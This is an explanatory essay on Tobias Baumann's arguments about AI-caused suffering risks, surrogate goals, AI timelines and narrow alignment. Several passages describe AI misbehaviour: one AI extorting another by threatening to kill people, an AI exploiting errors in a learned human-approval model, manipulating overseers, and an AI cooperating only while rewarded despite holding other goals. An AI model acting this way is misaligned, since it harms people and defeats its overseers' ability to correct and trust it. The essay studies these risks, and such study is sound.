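# Tobias Baumann's case for putting AI suffering risks ahead of extinction

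## What are s-risks, and how could AI cause them?

S-risks, short for suffering risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The concept developed among effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with limited money and time. Those concerned about the far future had mostly worried about human extinction. Tobias Baumann is one of the writers who think preventing s-risks should take priority over preventing extinction, though in a 2020 essay he endorsed this view only to a moderate degree. Much of his early work concerns artificial intelligence.

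Baumann has worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. By 2017 he was writing for the blog of the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which let its bloggers pursue their own ideas. Many of these posts also appeared on his own website about s-risks. In 2020 he and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. Its stated top priority is avoiding worst-case futures. Vinding writes in *About* that he decided to leave the organisation in 2026.

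### What counts as an s-risk

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) took its definition from an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which describes s-risks as events that would cause astronomical suffering, vastly more than Earth has ever seen. The current FAQ keeps this definition but opens with a different one, which requires the suffering to be "cosmically significant" compared with the suffering expected in the future anyway. The two definitions cover slightly different events. If the future will contain a great deal of suffering whatever happens, an event could cause more suffering than all of history and still be insignificant by the newer standard.

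By Baumann's account, an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, so factory farming does not qualify. A future could qualify even if most of its inhabitants live well. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. In populations of that size, the misery of a tiny fraction would outweigh the suffering from every atrocity and illness in Earth's history.

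An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is a wider term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for any risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Baumann's FAQ explains that existential risks and s-risks overlap, but that either can occur without the other. An uncontrolled AI could both ruin humanity's prospects and fill the universe with suffering. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk, because nobody would be left to suffer. A thriving civilisation might depend on what Baumann calls suffering subroutines, which are useful pieces of software that resemble the pain-producing parts of our brains closely enough to suffer. That would be an s-risk even though humanity had, in one sense, fulfilled its potential.

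Whether an s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what one means by humanity's potential, as Baumann points out. Someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will count every s-risk as an existential risk by definition. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel, speaking for the Foundational Research Institute, presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, with an exception for people who would accept a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also treats them as a special class of existential risk. The classification matters less than the practical difference between s-risks and extinction risks. Daniel gives the example of a disaster shelter, which might save humanity from dying out but would do little to change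 what kind of future the survivors build.

Longtermism, a term that comes up throughout Baumann's work, is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. In an introduction to s-risks published a month before the FAQ, Baumann (2017) starts from the idea that suffering is just as bad if it happens later, and adds that future populations will probably be much larger than ours. However, he says in a footnote that he does not think the far future is many orders of magnitude more important than the present.

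Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. Some proponents think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, while others think that making people happy matters but creating additional happy people does not. Baumann says that his focus on s-risks rests on his values and doesn't require unusual pessimism about the future. For readers with other values, his FAQ gives a rule of thumb from Althaus, which is to multiply the weight you give suffering relative to happiness by the ratio of suffering to happiness you expect. A high product favours working on s-risks, and a low one favours working to prevent extinction.

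### Side effects, malice and nature

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorts these risks by the mechanism that produces the suffering. He offers his examples as informed guesses and suspects that together they may cover only a small part of the danger.

Incidental s-risks arise when the most efficient way to achieve a goal causes suffering as a side effect, and nobody with power cares enough to accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming has this structure on a smaller scale. In the AI version, artificial minds take the place of the animals, assuming that sufficiently complex software can feel. Such minds would have advantages over biological ones, so creating them in vast numbers would be profitable. People would find it hard to sympathise with minds so alien, and there is no reliable test for sentience in a system very unlike a human brain.

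Baumann thinks AI programs put to work might suffer because of how they learn. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that learning may go faster with negative rewards, and a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner (a program that learns from reward and penalty) might experience those as something like pain. He also thinks an advanced AI might cause suffering by simulating huge numbers of people to study human psychology or predict what an opponent will do. Bostrom calls this mindcrime, which means harm to sentient beings who exist only inside a superintelligent AI's own thinking.

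All of this depends on whether software can suffer, which Baumann does not claim to know. He notes that several popular theories of consciousness allow it in principle, and thinks that a possibility we cannot rule out is enough for moral concern. That seems right as a reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how likely the scenario is. A negative reward in a present-day learning algorithm is a number, and nobody has shown that any experience goes with it.

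Agential s-risks arise when someone causes harm on purpose. Baumann's human examples are sadism, hatred of an out-group and the desire for revenge, all of which would be worse in a dictator with advanced technology. His AI example is extortion, which requires no hatred. Suppose one AI system controls large financial resources and has learned what humans care about. If another system wants those resources, its most effective threat might be to do whatever humans would find most terrible, such as killing people. The suffering occurs if the target refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat. The systems would need enormous power to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so Baumann places such threats in escalating conflicts between very capable agents.

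Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals suffering on many planets would be an example, though Baumann gives none involving AI. If humans carried the wildlife there, he would call the result incidental. He worries less about natural s-risks because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. DiGiovanni also uses Baumann's three categories in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

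Baumann argues that because s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, the chance of at least one may be appreciable even if each scenario is improbable. This is true only if the separate chances are not vanishingly small. A long list of scenarios cannot show that, so he also relies on factory farming as a precedent.

### Worst-case AI safety and surrogate goals

Most technical work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as humans want. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann proposes narrower research into technical measures that would stop AI from causing astronomical suffering, even if other safety work fails. These measures should keep an AI system from creating suffering as a means to its ends and from making terrible threats, or at least from carrying them out. They should also ensure that other agents have no reason to create suffering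 in order to extort the system.

Alignment does not prevent extortion. If anything, it gives a blackmailer a target, because threats to human welfare can influence an AI that cares about it. More generally, Baumann thinks it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment research also turned out to be the best way to reduce s-risks. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that such coincidences are common in computer science, where the same search algorithms serve very different queries. Someone replied that people could in principle align an AI with the goal of preventing s-risks, but in practice will align it with human values or some commercial aim.

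Baumann's main proposal against extortion is the surrogate goal, a harmless goal added to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent really values. He explains it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a February 2018 post on the institute's blog, and acknowledges that the idea first came up in a conversation with Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on game theory and AI. In his example, Alice wants money but wants even more to stay alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Her utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) changes from U to U + V, where V is a heavy penalty for the sphere. Bob learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice pays, she loses her money,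 as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

Baumann admits that people can hardly rewrite their desires like this, but the designers of an AI system could build in the extra goal from the start.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob demands something worth 10 to him and 10 to Alice. Killing Alice would leave him worse off by 2, and making the sphere would leave him worse off by 1.9. Under Alice's new goals, her death and the sphere are equally bad, each a loss of 100. She gives in four times out of five. Otherwise she thinks Bob is bluffing and refuses, and he carries out the threat to protect his reputation.

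| Threat and outcome | Bob | Alice, by her new goals | Alice, by her original goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either threat, Alice pays | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Death threat, Alice refuses | −2 | −100 | −100 |
| Sphere threat, Alice refuses | −1.9 | −100 | 0 |
| Average for the death threat | +7.6 | −28 | −28 |
| Average for the sphere threat | +7.62 | −28 | −8 |

Bob does slightly better with the sphere, so he threatens the sphere. Under her new goals, Alice finds the two threats equally frightening and gives in equally often. But measured by her original goals, her average loss has dropped from 28 to 8. The remaining 8 is ransom, and Baumann is clear that a surrogate goal does nothing about ransom.

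Bob's margin of 0.02 is small because Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave the blackmailer's prospects as nearly unchanged as possible. If the new goal made extortion less profitable, Bob might punish Alice for adopting it by targeting her original goals, and if it made extortion much more profitable, she would attract more of it. The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original goals. Preventing murder would be useless as a surrogate goal, for example, because a death threat would target both. Finally, the surrogate goal should not distract the agent in ordinary life. It could lie dormant until somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then have to tell threats from ordinary bargaining, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

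Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not endorse its own values on reflection. Baumann acknowledges that because Alice now dreads the sphere, she has reason to protect this new goal with another surrogate, or to get rid of it. He proposes that she commit to never changing her goals again, but concedes in a footnote that it is not clear how to implement such a commitment.

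### Two obstacles

Baumann's follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes two obstacles that he regards as key. One is private information. Alice has to choose a surrogate goal that Bob will prefer to threaten, but she may not know enough about him to do so. Suppose that, unknown to Alice, Bob could kill her at a cost of only 1. The death threat is then worth 7.8 to him on average, more than the 7.62 he gets from threatening the sphere, so he goes back to threatening her life. Alice could guard against this by choosing a sphere that costs just 0.9 to make. But if killing her would instead cost Bob 50, he would have left her alone without the sphere, since the death threat would lose him 2 on average. The cheaper sphere gives him a threat worth making, and Alice loses 8 on average. Baumann concludes that the more surely a surrogate goal deflects threats, the worse the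 agent's bargaining position becomes. His later paper, *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), models the problem mathematically.

The other obstacle is a conflict between credibility and non-interference. Bob will threaten the sphere only if he believes that Alice cares about it, and people usually judge what someone cares about by what they do. Alice avoids traffic and goes to the doctor, so Bob can see that she values her life. A well-designed surrogate goal provides no such evidence, because she is supposed to ignore it until somebody threatens her. She could show that she cares by spending money on hunting down platinum spheres, but that would waste the money. Baumann hopes that AI systems, unlike people, will be able to avoid this conflict, if developers can build them so that anyone can inspect their goals.

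The version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* on his own site adds two more difficulties, both illustrated with a fist fight. The first is that your opponent expects a punch in the face to work because it works on everyone, so you alone cannot persuade him that you would mind a light tap on the chest far more. The second is that a punch may knock you out, which a tap will not do however much you have decided to hate it.

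There is now some evidence on whether an AI system can be given such a goal. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each pairs an ordinary threat (say, to spend $100 on negative advertisements about the user's business) with a surrogate threat that costs the blackmailer the same (to burn $100). They wanted the model to give in to both equally often. Just telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked worst. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then answers the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals.

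These were models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also tested only the target's behavior. It didn't involve convincing a blackmailer, and Baumann expected credibility to be the difficulty. Theoretical work has moved on to a broader class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party at least as well off however the conflict would have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends this work to agreements that include side payments.

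## Why give s-risks priority over preventing extinction?

In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) examines three premises that the case for putting s-risks first needs. The first is longtermism, the view that we should concentrate on improving the long-term future. The second is suffering focus, the view that within that effort, avoiding severe suffering should come before other goals, such as humanity's survival. The third is worst-case focus, the view that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. Baumann raises objections to all three and says each can be accepted to a greater or lesser degree. The second part of his book, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), has a chapter on each premise and one on cognitive biases.

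### Longtermism

Baumann still argues for longtermism, as he did in 2017, on the grounds that later suffering is just as bad and future populations will probably be much larger. But he questions how much we can influence the far future, since we know very little about what it will look like. Later generations can undo most of what we do, and they will often be better placed to solve their own problems. We will also never learn whether our efforts worked.

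Baumann considers an argument that the size of the future gives us no extra reason to work on it. Suppose the future holds a thousand times as many people as the present, all with an equal say. The stakes are a thousand times higher, but each person's influence is a thousand times smaller, so the two effects cancel out. Baumann replies in a footnote that people alive today are probably not in an equal position, because we can influence our successors but they cannot influence us. He adds that an altruist who sees no good opportunity now can invest money for later. His compromise is to focus on the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now and hope that this leads to better outcomes in the very long term.

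The book keeps the worry about diluted influence but adds an answer. According to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann thinks current efforts are very likely to be effective because so few people have worked on s-risks. This argument is weaker than it sounds. While a neglected problem may offer easy gains, people may also neglect it because nobody knows how to make progress. The 2020 essay was more careful, noting that future people may take up the problem, which would make it less neglected than it looks.

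In a 2023 Future of Life Institute interview, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, Baumann gave historical examples, including Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law. He thinks they could reasonably expect those ideas to do good in the long run. But we pick such examples with hindsight, and Baumann had made much the same point earlier in the interview about Jesus, who to his contemporaries was probably one preacher among many.

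### Suffering focus

This premise depends on both values and forecasts. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness will accept it under almost any forecast. Someone who weighs the two equally may still accept it if they expect a moral catastrophe or think reducing suffering is easier than creating happiness.

Baumann raises the objection that the future may contain little suffering anyway. Better technology should make it easier to get what we want without hurting anyone. Many people try to do good, while few want to cause harm for its own sake, and the world has improved on many measures. Baumann considers this weak evidence, given how little we know about the future, and he thinks pessimism becomes more plausible once we count animals. Factory farming has grown rapidly in recent decades. He concedes that cultured meat may make it obsolete within a century, but still thinks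 it is a bad sign that factory farming happened.

In the book, Baumann also appeals to readers who reject suffering-focused ethics. According to Rozas, he argues that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, should care about s-risks too, because the risks are not negligible and any plausible moral view must be concerned with reducing suffering. But this argument doesn't give them a reason to put s-risks ahead of extinction, which for them could mean losing an enormous amount of happiness.

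### Three futures

To explain worst-case focus, Baumann adapts a simple model of three possible futures from earlier work on the priorities of people who care most about preventing bad outcomes. The first future has no severe suffering, thanks to better technology and morals. The second has about as much suffering as today, because factory farms or something like them continue and nobody does enough for wild animals. In the third, an s-risk occurs and causes suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann claims that the gap between today's level and the astronomical level is so much larger than the gap between today's level and zero that preventing the astronomical future matters most, even though it is less likely.

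Baumann gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose today's level of suffering is 1 unit and the astronomical level is a million. If one altruist can shift one percentage point of probability from a future like today's to a future without suffering, that prevents 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units in expectation. If another can shift only a thousandth of a percentage point from the astronomical future to the one like today's, that prevents 0.00001 × 999,999, or about 10 units, which is about a thousand times as much.

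The result depends on the assumption that the s-risk is a million times as bad as the present. If it were only a thousand times as bad, the two altruists would do almost equally well. The model also leaves out outcomes of intermediate severity. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an s-risk with 10,000 units of suffering, and a 50% chance of a merely bad future with 100 units. The s-risk then contributes 10 units of expected suffering and the merely bad future contributes 50. Baumann admits that it is unclear how much expected suffering lies in worst cases and how much in average or middling futures. His analysis supports a moderate but not exclusive focus on worst cases.

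The essay says only that it seems hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to cancel out their scale. Rozas reports that in the book, Baumann puts their probability at no lower than one in a thousand. If an s-risk means a million units of suffering, even this minimum contributes 1,000 units in expectation, while a future like today's contributes at most 1. But this probability is a judgement, and nobody can measure it.

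### Pascal's mugging

An argument that multiplies small probabilities by enormous stakes can seem to justify absurd conclusions. *Non-Negligible*, a post by the Center for Reducing Suffering, illustrates this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks Pascal for $100 and promises him an infinite amount of money tomorrow. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an infinite prize multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so Pascal apparently ought to pay.

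Baumann denies that s-risks are a case of it. In another interview from 2023, Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he said a large-scale moral catastrophe does not seem far-fetched to him because factory farming already follows a similar pattern.

This addresses the chance that an s-risk happens, but not the chance that a particular person's work prevents one. One in a thousand is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging, but the second altruist above changed the probability by one in 100,000, and a real person might change it by far less. Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that if the future holds a million or a billion times as many beings as the present, the numbers outweigh the difficulty of knowing what to do. He granted that some people would find this unsatisfying. They have a point, because the argument depends almost entirely on the size of the future. Rozas complains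 that the book overlooks the problem.

Baumann's response is mostly practical. He wants people to take speculative ideas seriously but not too seriously, and to keep helping animals and people now. For the long term he recommends research and building a community, which would put later generations in a better position to act.

But even research can do harm. Baumann agrees that work on artificial sentience might make it easier to create minds that suffer, and he worries about a backlash if advocates communicate strange-sounding ideas carelessly. If the second altruist's project had a 55% chance of saving 10 units and a 45% chance of adding 10, its expected benefit would drop from 10 units to 1. Baumann also concedes, in a footnote to the 2020 essay, that s-risks could be far less tractable than suffering on smaller scales. If the second altruist were a thousand times less effective, the advantage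 would disappear.

### Uncertainty and bias

Baumann himself gives a good reason to distrust factors of a thousand. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, he imagines two interventions. Our best guess is that A will spare a billion beings from suffering and B will spare a thousand. If we think there is a 10% chance that B helps a billion too, its expected impact is 10% × 1,000,000,000 + 90% × 1,000, or about 100 million. A is then only ten times better than B. The same holds if A helps 10^50 beings, as long as we give B a 10% chance of matching it.

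In the example of the two altruists, the one working towards a future without suffering might, for instance, persuade people to care about animals, which could make them kinder to artificial minds later. If we think there is a 10% chance that this work reduces s-risks as much as the other altruist's work does, its expected benefit rises from 0.01 units to about 1. Working on s-risks directly is still ten times better, down from a thousand.

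Max Daniel objected that the argument can be reversed. If B helps a thousand beings and A helps either a thousand or 10^50, A is better by a huge margin. Baumann replied that this works only if we are certain that B cannot also have an astronomical effect, and he doubts that we can be. He still sees a point in setting priorities despite this uncertainty. Someone with ten years to improve the world could spend eight looking for a project ten times as good and still do twice as much good in the remaining two.

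Baumann suggests that cognitive biases might lead people to dismiss s-risks too quickly. The topic is depressing, so wishful thinking may lead them to look away. We also tend to prefer solving a small problem completely to partly solving a large one. Going from 10 units of suffering to 0 feels better than going from 100 to 90, though both prevent 10 units. But the essay also lists biases that could favor focusing on s-risks, including pessimism and an illusion of control over the future. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Baumann said that science-fiction scenarios may be more exciting than practical work, and that it might be arrogant to call everyone else biased. On balance, he still thinks the tendency to look away is strong. Even if he is right, that explains why people neglect s-risks but is little evidence of how likely they are.

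### Extinction in the same terms

Humanity survives in all three of Baumann's futures, so his model cannot rank work on s-risks against work on extinction. He does not write out that comparison as a formula, but it is easy to do. If we count an empty world as zero, preventing extinction is worth

change in the probability of survival × (H − w × S)

where H is the happiness we expect if humanity survives, S is the suffering we expect, and w is the weight we give to suffering relative to happiness. Preventing an s-risk is worth

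change in the probability of the s-risk × w × A

where A is the suffering avoided.

Suppose the same effort could either raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points or lower the chance of an s-risk by 0.01 percentage points, and the s-risk would involve 5,000 units of suffering. These numbers are also invented, and the units differ from those used above.

| Weight on suffering (w) | Happiness expected (H) | Suffering expected (S) | Value of preventing extinction | Value of preventing the s-risk |
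|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | +5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 | −1 | +10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 | +9 | +5 |

With equal weights and a fairly happy future, preventing extinction takes priority. A weight of 3 reverses this, and at a weight of 20 survival counts as a loss. Under a gloomier forecast, preventing s-risks comes out slightly ahead even with equal weights, while under a very happy one, preventing extinction stays ahead at a weight of 10. Moral views that in practice recommend preventing bad outcomes are sometimes called downside-focused, and those that recommend bringing about good ones upside-focused. As the table shows, the same moral view can be either, depending on the forecast.

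How much we can change the probabilities matters just as much. If the effort against the s-risk achieved only a tenth as much, preventing extinction would come out ahead in the second row, by 0.7 to 0.15. The rule of thumb in Baumann's FAQ leaves this out because it is based only on weights and forecasts. In the 2020 essay, he prefers to ask how much suffering we could prevent, and how much happiness we could create, with extra resources. He thinks asking only how much of each the future contains nudges people towards extinction work by default.

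People disagree about every term. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a survey in which people on average gave misery somewhat more weight than equally intense happiness, and concludes that popular moral views imply a priority on preventing futures with many miserable beings. But a slight extra weight would not be enough in the first row of the table, where s-risks take priority over extinction only at a weight of about 1.7.

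Others would leave the happiness of future people out of the formula altogether because they accept the Asymmetry, roughly the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives does not make it better. Baumann notes that this view, combined with longtermism, could imply a focus on s-risks. People who accept the Asymmetry may still want to prevent extinction for the sake of everyone alive today, whose deaths the formula does not count.

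One can reach a similar conclusion without any special view about suffering. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew argues that longtermists should use a decision theory that lets them give extra weight to worse outcomes, rather than simply maximise expected value. This can reverse the longtermist case for preventing extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, by contrast, concludes that survival is good in expectation. It argues that the very best and very worst futures mostly determine that expected value, and that more agents will try to bring about good things than bad ones. This is a reasonable point against s-risks caused by malice, but it is less convincing against those that arise as side effects, because they can occur without anyone wanting the suffering.

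The cause of extinction also matters. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no humans to spread suffering into space, but an AI that killed everyone might spread it itself. Even someone who cares only about suffering could therefore have reason to prevent extinction by AI. And if a catastrophe left some survivors, they might rebuild civilisation with worse values and reach space anyway.

### The empty universe

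A moral theory that counts survival as a loss implies that an empty universe would be better. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell considers this a serious defect. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, he argues that any adequate theory must recognise that some things are good in themselves and that utopia is clearly better than an empty void.

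The Center replies that many people with suffering-focused views can agree with him that a genuine utopia is better than a void. Some of them think happiness is good but cannot make up for severe suffering. Others think happiness and suffering are equally important, but that we have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to make happy people happier. The objection does apply to what the Center calls minimalist views, on which wellbeing is just the absence of bad things. But the Center says even minimalists do not value emptiness for its own sake, because they would also rank a joyful world with no suffering among the best.

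The Center notes that total utilitarianism, a view Chappell is sympathetic to, implies that we should fill an empty void with torture chambers if we could also add enough lives that are barely worth living. Many people will find that at least as hard to accept as indifference between utopia and nothing.

I think the reply answers the charge as worded, but not Chappell's main complaint. Minimalists are indifferent between a perfect utopia and a void, and since any realistic future will contain some suffering, they would rank the void above it. The Center accepts that even suffering-focused people who value happiness may prefer a void to a would-be utopia with extreme suffering.

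### Baumann's own position

This objection applies less to Baumann than to the minimalists. He told Sentientism that he broadly subscribes to suffering-focused ethics but would not necessarily say that only suffering matters. Creating more happy beings doesn't seem urgent to him compared with helping those who are badly off.

The interviewer also raised antinatalism, the view that people should stop having children, which would end human suffering by ending humanity. Baumann rejected it as a strategy, saying it would achieve little and provoke an enormous backlash. He called it toxic and counterproductive to preventing s-risks, said there are far more effective ways to prevent them, and warned against fanaticism about any single value. Although some weights in the table make humanity's survival a net negative, he doesn't conclude that anyone should work towards extinction.

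Baumann would rather look for projects that people with different values can support. In the 2020 essay, he mentions improving the political system and keeping malevolent people out of power, which would be good in many possible futures and by many moral standards. Such projects make much of the argument about priorities unnecessary. He also told the Future of Life Institute that people working on s-risks should emphasise cooperation that benefits all sides and keep their ideas out of the culture war.

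Baumann concludes that all three premises are plausible but not unassailable, and writes that he "would endorse moderate versions of those premises but not strong ones". He finds the case for prioritising s-risks moderately convincing, and considers further work on s-risks valuable, though not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

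## What did Baumann expect from AI, and how did his priorities change?

Most of Baumann's forecasts about AI date from around 2018. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, was very unlikely to arrive soon. He also expected AI systems to do broadly what their operators wanted, though this did not reassure him much about s-risks. Partly because of these forecasts, he wrote less about AI over the next few years and more about politics and moral values.

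### The case against short timelines

In late 2018 some effective altruists thought AGI had perhaps a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Baumann put the chance at no more than 1–2%.

His simplest argument was that progress was too slow for AGI to be ten years away. If it were that close, he would have expected ground-breaking results all the time, and he didn't see them. The best candidate was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but even that did not seem exceptional to him. He would have been more impressed by a system that trained on one game and could then play many others well.

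AI progress could still speed up, but Baumann saw little reason to expect it. Technologies that attract serious investment tend to improve smoothly, as the top speed of cars and the memory of computers did. AI might one day accelerate AI research, but he argued that it would already have to be highly intelligent to do so. He also doubted that more money would make a large difference, since there was plenty of excitement about AI and the bottleneck might be a shortage of talented researchers.

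The best replies came from readers of the post. One pointed out that many important measures of AI, including computing power, had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012. Another argued that intelligence scales with computing power, so money could buy progress even without new ideas, and gave at least a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. That answer has held up better than the one he gave seven months later, when he put AGI "at least 30 years away", partly because he accepted Baumann's point that short timelines would be obvious if they were true.

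Some people defended the 10% figure by saying that nobody knows what will happen. Baumann replied that the same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. With 20 such independent possibilities, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, which is far too high given how rarely such things happen. This is a good objection to choosing 10% out of ignorance, but it doesn't apply to estimates based on trends in computing power.

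It is also odd for Baumann to treat 1–2% as negligible, given that he takes s-risks seriously at odds of one in a thousand.

### What share prices can tell us

Baumann was wary of expert opinion on AI timelines. He thought effective altruists who specialised in AI were a biased sample, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend years thinking about it. He trusted financial markets more, where mistakes cost money, and made the argument in *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* The post is undated, but he writes that Alphabet's shares had roughly doubled since the start of 2014, which suggests he wrote it in about 2018.

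Baumann put world output at about $78 trillion a year. If the company that built superintelligent AI captured only 5% of that, it would take in almost $4 trillion a year, and even a 10% chance of this should make its shares far more valuable. Alphabet had owned DeepMind since 2014, yet its shares had done no better than the NASDAQ-100 index. Over the period of the AlphaGo match, they rose about 4%, while the index rose 2%. Baumann concluded that investors confidently rejected a 10% chance of AGI within ten years.

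*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives four reasons to distrust this kind of inference. If AI escapes human control, shares will be worth nothing, so investors who expect that have no reason to pay more for them. If it stays under control, a government may seize the profits, or the company may have promised to limit them. The winning company may not be listed on a stock exchange, as OpenAI was not at the time. Finally, rapid growth would raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. In the simplest model, a share's price is P = D/r, where D is the yearly profit per share and r is the discount rate. If D doubles from $10 to $20 but r rises from 5% to 12%, the price falls from $200 to about $167.

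Baumann had anticipated the point about governments. He thought it would reduce expected profits a little, but not by orders of magnitude, because the company gets extremely rich in other plausible scenarios. That seems right, but he had no answer to the problem of interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish prefer to look at long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation), which should rise whether people expect AGI to enrich them or to kill them. In a companion post, they observe that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, which suggested that either AGI was far off or markets were wrong. This would give Baumann much of his conclusion from a better premise. But *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* raises a difficulty with betting on AGI. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the theory that prices reflect all available information.) Investors who make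 that bet tie up their money until they are either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. When a reader made a similar point to Baumann, he replied that we would see some strong reaction if investors believed anything so momentous.

### Why aligned AI could still cause an s-risk

In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, posted on 29 December 2018, Baumann turned from when advanced AI would arrive to how it would behave. He uses "narrow alignment" to mean that AI systems behave broadly as their human operators intend, whether or not those intentions are good. He put the chance of this at about 90% based on his own reasoning, then lowered it to about 80% because other thoughtful people were less optimistic.

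One reason was that AI would probably develop gradually and across many systems, so people could fix safety problems as they arose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments that only gradual development helps, since an economy of AIs would be harder to control than a few. Baumann answered that a fault in one system would at least not let it take over the world. But he agreed that many AIs are not clearly safer overall. He added that from his suffering-focused perspective they seem worse than one system that takes over quickly, because they are more likely to come into conflict.

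Baumann also expected people to spend heavily on alignment once the problem became obvious, because a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what you want is not much use. He argued that researchers can design an AI's goals and internal structure freely, that they need only one approach that works, and that nobody is trying to stop them. Dai replied that late spending may not help if the research has to happen in sequence. He also thought companies had an incentive to make AI useful only in the short term, and that a system with quite different goals might cooperate as long as it kept getting rewards. Baumann said buyers who care about the long term would want something better, but conceded that they may find it hard to tell the difference. This is a serious gap in his case, because demand from these buyers won't push companies to build better systems if the buyers can't identify them.

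Even without these advantages, Baumann thought existing ideas held some promise. In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, he imagines a neural network that reads a description of an outcome and predicts how much a human overseer would approve. Developers could then train an AI to score highly with this network. He argues that the network wouldn't have to be perfect, because even a rough model of what people want would reflect that they don't want an AI to manipulate them or to lock in its first guess about their values.

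The AI researcher Adam Gleave shared Baumann's general optimism but not this part of it. He wrote that a powerful AI would find and exploit the errors in the network, and that with the methods of the time, a system could do very well by a learned measure of success and worse than random at the real task. Dai doubted that even people can reliably tell help from manipulation when either comes from something unlike any human. Baumann said he still had an intuition that the idea had a fairly simple core, but wasn't sure how to put it into words.

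In the same discussion, Baumann still said he would put the chance of something going wrong with AI at much more than 10%, and plausibly more than 50%, if one also counts changing values, conflicts involving AI and economic pressures that override human values.

An aligned AI does what its operator wants, and the operator may be cruel or indifferent, so alignment alone rules out neither agential nor incidental s-risks. AI systems that are each loyal to a different owner could also compete in ways that produce a result nobody wanted. Baumann compares this to the economy, which people drive but which does not always serve human interests. He thinks it is not obvious that alignment would reduce expected suffering.

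He therefore advises people who want to reduce suffering to assume that narrow alignment will succeed and to work on the remaining dangers, for instance with surrogate goals. But a high chance of alignment does not justify this by itself. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of success and, using invented figures, an s-risk follows 1% of the time if it succeeds and 2% if it fails. Aligned AI then contributes 0.8 percentage points of risk and misaligned AI 0.4. If failure led to an s-risk 10% of the time, misaligned AI would contribute 2 points, and preventing misalignment would look much more important. Baumann acknowledges in a footnote that the advice also depends on how easily we can influence each kind of AI.

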